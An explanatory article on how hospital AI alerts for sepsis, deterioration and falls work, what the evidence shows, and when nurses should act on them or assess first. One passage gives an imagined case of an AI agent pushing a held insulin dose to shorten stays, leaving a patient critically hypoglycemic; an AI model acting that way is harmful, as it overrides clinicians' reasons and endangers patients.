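# Checks a nurse should make before acting on an AI clinical alert

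## What an AI alert tells a nurse and how it is produced

An AI alert is a warning that hospital software issues when a model trained on past patients' data gives a current patient a high risk score for a problem such as sepsis, a fall or sudden decline. It is one form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, scores or recommendations. The alert usually appears in the electronic health record and often includes a recommended action, such as drawing blood cultures or giving fluids. A bedside nurse may be the first to see the alert and is commonly the one who would carry out the action.

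### The alerts a nurse meets

Many of these tools warn of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs (a faster pulse, a slight fever, some confusion) are easy to attribute to other causes. Brydges, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, gives the example of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which analyzes vital signs and laboratory results and alerts nurses to subtle changes. Alerts for general deterioration work in much the same way but predict a wider range of outcomes, typically transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death from any cause. A high score on a general deterioration alert gives the nurse reason to worry but does not provide a diagnosis.

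Fall alerts can also draw on free-text nursing notes, which contain much of what nurses know about a patient's steadiness. Brydges describes language-processing software that searches these notes for patients at high risk of falling. Wearable sensors and remote monitors transmit vital signs continuously, so a warning can arrive between rounds about a patient nobody has looked at for an hour.

The newest addition is large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which write text such as chart summaries for handoff or draft orders. The nurse sees no score or threshold, and a single fluent sentence may combine a fact from the chart, a guess about its cause and a suggestion about what to do. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, describes the night shift of a fictional nurse, Susan, assembled from real nurses' experiences. A virtual nurse on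 a screen sends her to a patient at risk of falling. Later she looks for errors in AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders for another patient. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

Nurses used risk scores long before AI alerts. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) gives points for abnormal pulse, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and alertness. The Braden scale rates the risk of pressure injuries from factors such as mobility, moisture and nutrition. Wells and Park leave both out of their inventory of AI tools because experts set the points in advance instead of a model learning them from data. Software can apply such rules automatically. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes one such alert, which fires when at least three of five measurements (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white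 cell count and glucose) meet the range criteria set in the hospital's system.

Alerts from a fixed rule and a learned model can look identical on the screen. If the alert came from a fixed rule, a nurse can get a complete explanation of why it fired and check it by hand against the chart. A learned model can take account of far more of the record, including combinations that no expert wrote down, but nobody can redo its calculations at the bedside.

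### From the chart to the screen

The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 is a good example because many nurses already work with it. Epic Systems, whose electronic health record leads the US market, released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

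Epic developed version 2 on past records from three health systems, and a hospital can then retrain it on its own patients' records. Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, with about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023. The model learns from encounters labeled as sepsis or not sepsis according to a research definition called Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of this definition that counts a patient as having sepsis if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and if a standard score of organ function worsened by at least two points around the same time. A patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured or treated does not count. The model therefore learns to pick out patients who resemble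 those whom clinicians came to suspect and treat, which is close to, but not quite the same as, picking out patients with sepsis.

The model's inputs are age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing flowsheet assessments, medication, procedures and prior use of care. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers started from 900 candidate variables and that the model has 66 features.

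Version 2 calculates the score with a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a number. For example, a tree might first check whether the breathing rate is above some figure and, if so, whether the patient is older than some age. One tree is crude, so boosting builds many in order, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The sum of all the trees produces the score. Version 1 was a simpler regression model with fixed coefficients, so a given rise in heart rate increased the underlying sum by the same amount in every patient. In version 2, the effect of that same rise can depend on everything else in the record. An explanation such as "the heart rate set it off" may therefore be true of one alert but badly incomplete for another.

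The model can also run with blank fields, and at Mass General Brigham it mostly did so without filling them in. But when the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the software substituted room air. If nobody had charted the oxygen for a patient on four liters a minute, the software would have calculated the score as if the patient were breathing without supplemental oxygen.

Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a new score between 0 and 100 from the data in the chart at that time, so a blood pressure that a nurse has taken but not yet entered does not affect the score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count has come back, because those early scores vary too much, according to Wong and colleagues.

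A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of it, as Dutta and colleagues point out. To turn the score into a probability, a nurse would need to know how often patients with that score at that hospital have had sepsis.

The tool sends an alert when a patient's score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic suggested 25 for a first evaluation, but each health system sets its own threshold after local testing. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of the field, argues that the choice should depend on staffing and intensive care beds as well as the model's accuracy, since somebody has to respond to every alert. A patient who scores 28 will set off an alert in a hospital with a threshold of 25 but not in one with a threshold of 30. Many hospitals also let staff mute alerts for a period, commonly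 after someone has judged one to be false. During that time, the absence of an alert does not mean the patient's score is below the threshold.

### Estimate, protocol, instruction

By the time the warning reaches a nurse, it may be hard to distinguish from the hospital's protocol or from a colleague's instruction to follow that protocol.

The model estimates risk from the patient's chart, based on past patients who did or didn't go on to develop the condition. The hospital decides what should follow and sets this out in a protocol. According to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, sepsis alerts also serve to reinforce a standard set of treatment steps: tracking lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), drawing cultures, giving antibiotics quickly, giving enough intravenous fluid and keeping the circulation stable. The risk score doesn't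 determine these steps, and a hospital could attach a much milder response to the same score. Wong and colleagues mention a sepsis watchlist, a team huddle and a screening by the bedside nurse.

The instruction comes from a person, such as a physician who orders fluids or a charge nurse who says that bed 9 has a sepsis alert and needs a bolus. That person may have examined the patient or may know only about the alert, and the nurse has to ask to find out which. In Susan's case, a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learned gave her the estimate and the instruction together.

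The Qatari children's alert is handled in separate steps, and each handover gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. When the rule fires, a notification goes to the assigned nurse, who informs the physician. The physician decides whether the case meets the criteria and, if treatment is indicated, orders the "Golden Hour" set.

The estimate, the protocol and the instruction can each be right or wrong independently of the others. If the model flags a patient who has sepsis but whose kidneys no longer clear fluid, the estimate is right, but the standard volume of fluid may still do harm. If the tool flags sepsis in a patient two hours out of surgery whose racing pulse and falling blood pressure are due to bleeding, the estimate is wrong about the cause. Antibiotics won't treat the hemorrhage, but the patient still needs the nurse to go straight to the bedside and call the surgeon. An instruction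 can also be wrong by itself, as when a colleague reads out the wrong bed number or passes on the alert after another nurse has already given the first dose. And a physician who has just examined the patient may have good reason to order cultures even if a mistyped temperature triggered the alert.

A nurse who says "the alert is wrong" may doubt the estimate or the recommended action. Doubt about the estimate is a question about the patient's condition. A nurse who doubts the action may still fully accept the estimate, and needs to raise the matter with whoever can change the order.

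### What the accuracy terms mean

Published measures of accuracy concern the estimate only. They give no information about whether the attached treatment suits the patient.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. A tool with low sensitivity misses many of them, so the absence of an alert offers little reassurance. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, and low specificity means many needless alerts. When a hospital lowers the alert threshold, the tool catches more patients who have the condition but also flags more who don't, and raising the threshold does the reverse. A hospital that worries more about missed cases than unnecessary trips to the bedside will deliberately set a low threshold.

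A nurse looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is that something is wrong with the flagged patient. Positive predictive value measures this. It is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to develop, the condition, and it depends partly on how common the condition is. Where few patients have sepsis, even a small error rate among the many without it can produce more false alerts than true ones, so most of a tool's alerts can be wrong even if it has high sensitivity and high specificity. A tool's positive predictive value may also differ between units.

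### How widely hospitals use them

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) provide the best current US figures in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, using a survey of 2,203 hospitals conducted from April to October 2025. About 81% used AI of some kind, and 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks or health trajectories, for which the questionnaire gave sepsis and falls as examples. Hospitals also used AI for clinical decision support (54%), treatment recommendations (41%), and health monitoring, for instance through wearables (39%). A third used it to summarize charts for nursing handoff. Hospitals in a larger system were considerably more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, and small rural "critical access" hospitals were somewhat less likely to use it than others.

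According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organizations, representing 731 hospitals, ran version 2 of the company's model as of August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still ran version 1. A nurse who changes employer may well switch versions even though the alert looks the same.

These are counts of hospitals, so they don't show how many nurses receive alerts or how often. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses now use AI daily, but mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Alerts differ from these uses because they arrive without the nurse asking for them.

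People disagree about what a nurse should do in the first minutes after an AI sepsis alert. Some say the nurse should act at once, because sepsis worsens by the hour and the software may detect a change before anyone at the bedside does. Others say the nurse should assess the patient first, because the model uses only what is in the chart. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' perspectives, found some support for both views. Staff valued a prediction when the data were diffuse or when it came with a specific intervention, but nurses and acute care physicians held that they remained responsible for the decision. The two sides disagree about how often alerts are right, what the chart leaves out, whether a busy nurse can recognize bad advice, and who is responsible for the outcome. Bad advice can be harder to recognize because of automation bias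 (following the machine against other evidence) and alert fatigue (responding slowly or by reflex after too many useless warnings).

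## The case for acting on the alert at once

Acting on a sepsis alert at once matters because sepsis gets harder to reverse the longer it goes untreated. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 die in the hospital or leave for hospice care, according to federal figures that Hatfield (2025) cites. If an alert arrives before anyone at the bedside has noticed a change, a nurse who stops to debate it may delay urgent treatment.

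Hospitals lose much of that time before anyone calls for help. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* describes how patients on general wards often get worse unnoticed for long periods, even though measurable changes in their vital signs could usually have identified them. Many hospitals have rapid response teams, critical care staff who come to a ward patient when called. Most of the remaining failures happen at the call itself, because it depends on an individual at the bedside raising the alarm. High-reliability industries build in redundancy for this kind of weakness, so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. An automatic alert gives a hospital a second way to call for help when the nurse is busy in another room.

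Software can also check every patient's chart far more often than a nurse with a full assignment can. At Duke University's health system, a deterioration model described by the innovation institute DIHI pulls new data every 20 minutes and pages staff if a patient's risk is above the threshold. After each page, the software silences further notifications about that patient for six hours to limit alert fatigue. This is a good practical reason to respond to the first page, because a nurse who doesn't may not get another about that patient for half a shift.

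A protocol agreed in advance also saves time, because the nurse doesn't have to work out whom to call or persuade anyone before acting. When the nurse sees the alert first, any delay in responding holds up everyone who acts afterward. The nurse's response can also affect what the physician does next. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025) examined how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the care process. However, compliance measures only whether staff carried out the steps, not whether a particular patient needed them.

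### Sepsis alerts: TREWS and what followed

Much of the optimism about sepsis alerts goes back to 2022, when Suchi Saria and colleagues published three studies of TREWS, the sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health. Smith summarizes the results in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. Over two years at five hospitals, the tool produced alerts on nearly 32,000 cases, and clinicians evaluated almost 90% of them. Among patients with sepsis, the median time to first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for those whose alert clinicians dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed.

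Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without one. The researchers also didn't randomize patients to quick or slow confirmation. The groups depended on how quickly clinicians confirmed the alert, so the patients in them may have differed from the start.

When a patient has a high fever, falling blood pressure and an obvious pneumonia, a clinician will confirm the alert in minutes and would probably have ordered antibiotics just as fast without it. A patient whose sepsis looks like heart failure or alcohol withdrawal is more likely to end up in the slow group, and is harder to treat at any speed. Quick confirmation may also mean that the unit had enough staff that night, in which case those patients got everything else sooner too. Confirming sepsis is also very nearly the same decision as ordering antibiotics, so the two should be expected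 to go together. The researchers adjusted for presentation and severity, but they could only use what somebody had recorded. The result is good evidence that clinicians who accept an alert early also treat early, but much weaker evidence that pushing nurses to confirm faster would help the doubtful cases.

A later study measured deaths at UC San Diego Health, where researchers introduced COMPOSER, a system that continuously examines more than 150 variables for each emergency department patient. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths among the study's more than 6,200 patients with sepsis, meaning that about one in six expected deaths did not occur. This study also did not randomize patients, so other improvements in sepsis care may account for part of the reduction.

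SCREEN, a large randomized trial of electronic sepsis screening, tested an alert based on a fixed rule instead of a learned model. Wards started screening one after another in a random order (a stepped-wedge design). According to Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in the hospital within 90 days with screening, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) without it. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening. This design requires adjustment because the screened patients come mostly from later months, when other things have changed too, and the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, and screening didn't clearly change the number of rapid response calls or intensive care admissions, so it is hard to say what would have saved the additional patients.

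### Alerts that call the team directly

Some hospitals send the alert straight to the rapid response team. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) tested an early version of this approach in two ward areas of a British district hospital, where a monitoring system relayed abnormal vital signs to the team. They compared 2,139 patients before the change with 2,263 after it. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, more of them led to treatment such as fluids or antibiotics, and deaths fell from 173 to 147.

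In 2026, Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician at the New Jersey hospital group RWJBarnabas Health, and colleagues published a far larger study of the same idea, this time using a learned model. The model, the Epic Deterioration Index, combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age into a score every 15 minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the group chose 60 as the cutoff for the highest-risk category when it first set up the tool. It considered sending the alerts to the attending physician or the bedside nurse but chose the rapid response team instead.

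The study compared high-risk patients treated before the rollout with those treated after it, a total of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the odds of dying were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. If the program caused the whole fall, it prevented about one death for every 22 high-risk patients, a very large effect. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

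*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes the result as an association because the study was not randomized. Its before-and-after comparison also captures the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. RWJBarnabas had trained its staff and adjusted the alerts, and it was completing its move to Epic's record system while it developed the program. The researchers credit the combination of education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications, and Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

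The notification brought critical care specialists to assess the patient and decide whether the patient needed anything further. The study therefore supports getting an expert to the bedside quickly. It did not test giving a standard treatment to everyone who scored above 60.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers another hospital that used the same index but responded to it differently. In four general medicine units at this academic hospital, the alert started a joint workflow between nurses and physicians. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who score just above and just below the alert threshold. The two groups are usually about equally sick, but only the higher scores set off an alert, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the response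 to it. This design is closer to a randomized trial than a before-and-after comparison is, but it provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold. Among 9,938 patients, the researchers found that the intervention lowered the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

One hospital using the Epic index counted fewer rapid response calls as a success, while the RWJBarnabas program, using the same index, reported fewer deaths with about 50% more calls. Their different responses to the alert may explain this. A nurse and physician who confer early may prevent the crisis that leads to a call, whereas the RWJBarnabas program was designed to bring the rapid response team in sooner.

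The score may not be exceptional. *Epic deterioration index falls short*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers a comparison of early warning tools in which Epic's index ranked below the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system. An Epic spokesperson pointed to other research, including a Vanderbilt study in which the index did better than that score. If hospitals can get large improvements with a middling score, much of the benefit probably comes from the speed and skill of the people who respond.

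An older randomized trial also suggests that a correct warning is not enough by itself to change what happens to the patient. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* reports that Bailey and colleagues tested real-time alerts on 19,116 patients at one US hospital between 2007 and 2011. The alerts, which the hospital sent to the nurse manager, were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. Yet flagged patients in the alert group died or went to intensive care about as often as flagged patients in the control group.

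### CONCERN and the value of a nurse's worry

The best randomized evidence for a learned model comes from the CONCERN early warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), an unusual model that uses the way nurses chart to estimate how worried they are about a patient.

Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs change much, such as when a patient looks paler or takes longer to recover after being turned. A worried nurse checks more often and charts more, and the record stores the time of every entry. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) lists the patterns that the model picks up, including extra assessments, such as a breathing rate every two hours on an ordinary ward, and assessments at unusual times, such as a set of vital signs in the middle of the night. Withholding a scheduled drug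 also raises the risk estimate, since the usual reason is that the patient is unstable. Mentions of concern in the written notes raise it a little more.

CONCERN is a gradient-boosted tree model, the same general type as the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, trained on 217,166 hospital stays. It uses the previous 24 hours of charting to predict deterioration in the next 24. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, where the nurses, physicians and other prescribers on the patient's team can see it. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone. The developers report that CONCERN can identify deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems.

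Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to show the icon or continue usual care. Randomizing whole units makes sense because a nurse who used the icon for one patient could hardly ignore what they had learned from it when caring for the next. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. It excluded patients in hospice or palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

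In the units with the icon, 181 of 33,024 patients died, compared with 265 of 27,869 in the other units. The adjusted risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower with the icon. NEJM Journal Watch puts the death rates at 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The average stay was shorter, at 158 hours against 173, and the risk of sepsis was slightly lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were more common with the icon (505 patients against 377), with an adjusted risk about a quarter higher. The researchers interpret this as patients reaching intensive care while treatment could still help. There was no significant difference in cardiac arrests.

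The trial's death figures call for some caution because the analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event. If a patient went unexpectedly to intensive care on Monday and died there on Thursday, the trial recorded only the transfer. The CONCERN group had more of these transfers, so some of the apparent reduction in deaths could come from later deaths that weren't counted. The trial is still stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies because it randomly assigned which units got the icon.

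The trial's most important feature for a nurse deciding what to do about an alert is that the icon came with no recommended action. Hospital policies on deterioration and escalation stayed the same in both groups. Any benefit came from staff seeing the color and using their own judgment about the patient. The color mostly reflected the judgment of the nurses who had already been checking that patient more often. CONCERN showed their worry to a physician who might otherwise have waited for the blood pressure to fall.

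Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial and is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, has also used the trial's data to study delays in transfer. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) analyzes 54 patients whose CONCERN score rose in the 48 hours before an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Each additional hour between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death, and every patient who died was transferred at least 36 hours after the score rose.

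The estimated hourly increase is striking, since compounding it over ten hours would multiply the odds of death almost twelvefold, but 54 patients are too few to support a general rule. The patients also weren't assigned to early or late transfer. Some may have moved late because their condition was confusing or because there was no bed, and both could affect survival. The analysis adds to the reasons for not leaving a rising score unexamined until the next day, but it doesn't establish how much each hour of delay raises the risk for patients in general.

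### Fall alerts

Staff have much less time to prevent a fall. Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in Georgia, tested a sensor that uses light to detect movements that often come before a patient gets out of bed. The manufacturer's founder estimates that it can give 30 to 60 seconds' warning for some patients. The device alerts the staff and tells the patient at the same time that help is on the way.

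Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that the pilot unit had fewer falls and fewer falls with injury, and that Emory then extended the system to five more hospitals. The pilot was a quality-improvement project in a single unit, without randomization. Nurses and managers refined the workflow around the sensor during the project, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the sensor and how much from the extra attention to falls. A unit with fewer staff might get the same warnings but not reach the room in time.

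Fall alerts are the clearest case for acting immediately because the nurse responds by going to the patient, which also starts the assessment. If the alert was false, the nurse loses only the time a short walk takes.

### How far the argument from speed goes

Sepsis alerts can come with a list of treatments, and the argument for acting at once supports some parts of the response better than others. The TREWS researchers used a three-hour cutoff, and the deaths in Rossetti's analysis followed delays of 36 hours or more. Any harm that delay caused in these studies came from long periods without an effective response. A nurse can look at the patient, ask how they feel and repeat the vital signs in a few minutes. The studies give a nurse strong reason to go to the bedside promptly, and to call for help from there without waiting for certainty. If the patient is plainly collapsing, the nurse should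 call for help before making these checks.

None of these studies compared carrying out a recommended action without checking the patient with carrying it out after a quick check. Where the results were good, a person had usually assessed the alert or the patient before treatment. Clinicians evaluated the TREWS alerts, and critical care specialists assessed the patients at RWJBarnabas. The fall in deaths there is not evidence for giving a dialysis patient a standard volume of fluid just because a protocol lists it.

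Rossetti gives an imagined example of how acting immediately on an AI recommendation can cause harm. A hospital patient is due for insulin, but the meal hasn't arrived. The nurse holds the dose, because insulin without food can push blood sugar dangerously low, and gives the patient some crackers in the meantime. An AI agent assigned to shorten hospital stays finds that the insulin is late and recommends that the resident give it, in line with the protocol. The resident does, and the patient's glucose falls to a critical level. The missing dose looked like an oversight in the chart, and the resident could have learned the reason for it by asking the nurse.

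## The case for putting the nurse's own assessment first

Nurses who want their own assessment to come first argue that a person at the bedside takes in far more than anyone types into the record, as in the insulin example. "We have five senses, and computers only get input," says Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse and rapid response team member in Modesto, California, in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026). In the union publication *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (National Nurses United, 2024), Mitchell describes finding the sickest patients by asking other nurses whether they have concerns.

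Experienced nurses often call their own assessment "knowing the patient." Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, describe a nurse whose patient is recovering from surgery. Based on subtle changes in the patient's vital signs, an algorithm flags her as likely to get worse. The nurse knows that the patient's heart rate normally runs a little high and that she is anxious about going home tomorrow. The nurse can also see that her color is better than yesterday and her breathing easier. An assessment like this is more recent than the chart, and it uses the patient's own baseline instead of the model's comparison with other people.

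Most nurses who make this argument would still pay some attention to alerts. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul, using invented scenarios that included a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. The nurses said they would treat a recommendation as a prompt to check the monitor's reading and reassess the patient. One said that they already question doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow an AI's advice without question. However, 35 of the 38 had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care, so they were mostly predicting their own behavior.

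Conflicts between nurses and software seem fairly common. *Nurses vs. AI*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, cites a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, in which 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. The figure is only a rough guide, because the union campaigns for nurses' right to disregard automated advice and the question covered staffing as well as care.

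### Adam Hart and the dialysis patient

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. A few years ago, while helping in the emergency department, he listened to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. During the report, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take the patient to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

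When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys couldn't keep up with a large volume of fluid and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that would raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

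An earlier Associated Press story, published in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), ends differently, with the patient receiving a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Both versions rest on Hart's account, and they agree that Hart objected to the standard treatment and that a physician changed it. But if the physician did order a slow infusion, the woman needed some fluid, and the protocol was wrong about the amount and speed. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams.

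The flag appeared before anyone at the hospital had examined the woman. The protocol specified a treatment for flagged patients, and the charge nurse ordered Hart to give it. By the time he saw the catheter, he had to refuse a direct order rather than simply weigh the risk score against what he had found, so his clinical objection looked like defiance.

The charge nurse's position is understandable, because to someone who hasn't seen the catheter, a nurse who objects to giving fluids to a patient with very low blood pressure seems to be causing the delay that the protocol should prevent. The dispute ended only because a physician with the authority to change the order happened to be within earshot. Otherwise, Hart would have had to go and find one while the patient's blood pressure was still low.

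Hart objected to the recommended action, but he didn't deny in either version that the woman might have sepsis. His reason was her catheter, which the charge nurse could have confirmed by looking. This makes his objection stronger than one that depends on a nurse's general impression. The harm he expected never had a chance to happen, so the case can't show what the fluids would have done to her.

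### Melissa Beebe and the leukemia patient

In 2023, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, told The Wall Street Journal about an alert that warned one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukemia into account. "I know a septic patient when I see one," she said (quoted in PJ Media, 2023), adding that she had worked with cancer patients for 15 years.

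According to Beebe, hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis. She told the newspaper that she felt moral distress when she knew the right thing to do and couldn't do it.

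According to Becker's Hospital Review, UC Davis described its rules differently. The hospital said it recommends steps such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert but does not require them. It said a nurse who feels strongly that a step makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, and would not be disciplined for an override unless it was blatantly against standards of care. Both accounts could be sincere, because a nurse on a busy unit may experience a recommendation as an order if the only way around it is to call a physician and defend the decision.

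Beebe's case is weaker evidence than Hart's. Leukemia can make a white cell count abnormal without any infection, so there is good reason to doubt an alert that uses the count. But leukemia and its treatment also weaken the immune system, so these patients are at high risk of sepsis and can die of it quickly. If the laboratory cultured the blood, a negative result supports Beebe but doesn't rule out sepsis, because some patients with sepsis have negative cultures. The possible harm was also much smaller in Beebe's case, where the patient had a blood draw that he may not have needed, than in Hart's, where Hart believed the recommended action could kill the patient. A physician who knew all of Beebe's reasons might still have ordered the blood draw.

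### The BioButton at UC Davis

In November 2023, UC Davis Health announced that it was putting a wearable sensor, the BioButton, on patients in its bone marrow transplant and cancer services. The manufacturer, BioIntelliSense (2023), called the program "transformational" in the joint press release. Staff stick the device to the patient's upper left chest, and it records heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature up to once a minute. Software notifies staff of significant changes. UC Davis leaders hoped the data would eventually support AI that could anticipate bad outcomes, so the alerts nurses received may have been simpler than those from a machine-learning model.

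Beebe, the California Nurses Association's union representative at UC Davis, asked the hospital's leaders for a formal discussion before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. Beebe told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers and that she felt they saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. Hart's practical question about care also came across as an attitude problem.

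The hospital had also told nurses that the device could help with early detection of hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain), a particular danger for patients on that unit. Beebe replied that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. Before that, the patient becomes hard to rouse, slurs words or loses balance, and the BioButton measured none of these signs. This is a strong objection because the device would have missed the early stage even if its sensor and software had worked perfectly.

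Once the BioButton was in use, Beebe found its alerts vague, and following them up often turned up nothing. UC Davis dropped the device after a pilot of about a year. Beebe said nurses noticed the really sick patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring, which is a comparison with other equipment, not with nurses. Even so, the hospital confirmed that it had tested the device and decided against it, so this case does not rest on Beebe's account alone.

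The failure of one device doesn't rule out continuous monitoring. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study on surgical wards, found that a checklist of nurses' worries could help identify patients heading for complications. It recommends combining wireless monitors with nurses' routine assessments.

### How well nurses' worry predicts deterioration

Cases like these become known because the nurse turned out to be right, or at least because nobody could show otherwise. If a nurse dismisses an alert and the patient then goes into septic shock, neither the nurse nor the hospital is likely to publicize it. Two of the three cases also come from the same nurse, who speaks for a union. To find out how often nurses are right, researchers have to record nurses' judgments before anyone knows the outcome.

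*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often described feeling worried before vital signs changed. However, all the studies it covered were retrospective, so nurses may have remembered a vague unease more clearly after a patient had collapsed.

In *The fifth vital sign* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four Mayo Clinic units in Minnesota rated their worry about every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and updated the rating if it changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). Nurses identified 492 possible episodes of deterioration, and a panel of three reviewers who didn't know the scores confirmed 380 (77%).

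Worry also predicted transfer to intensive care. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed a transfer. This rose to 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a score of 4. Nurses' worry reached 0.92 on a common measure of how well a score separates patients who will have an event from those who won't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers note that this is higher than most published early warning scores achieve.

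The 77% is a positive predictive value, but it is not comparable with the figures for sepsis alerts, because the reviewers only had to agree that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician's visit. Even the highest level of worry was followed by a transfer to intensive care within a day only about 6% of the time. Worry can also help cause the transfer it predicts, since a worried nurse calls for help and the people who come may decide to move the patient. The panel reviewed only episodes that nurses had identified, so the study may have missed patients who got worse without the nurse noticing and then recovered on the ward.

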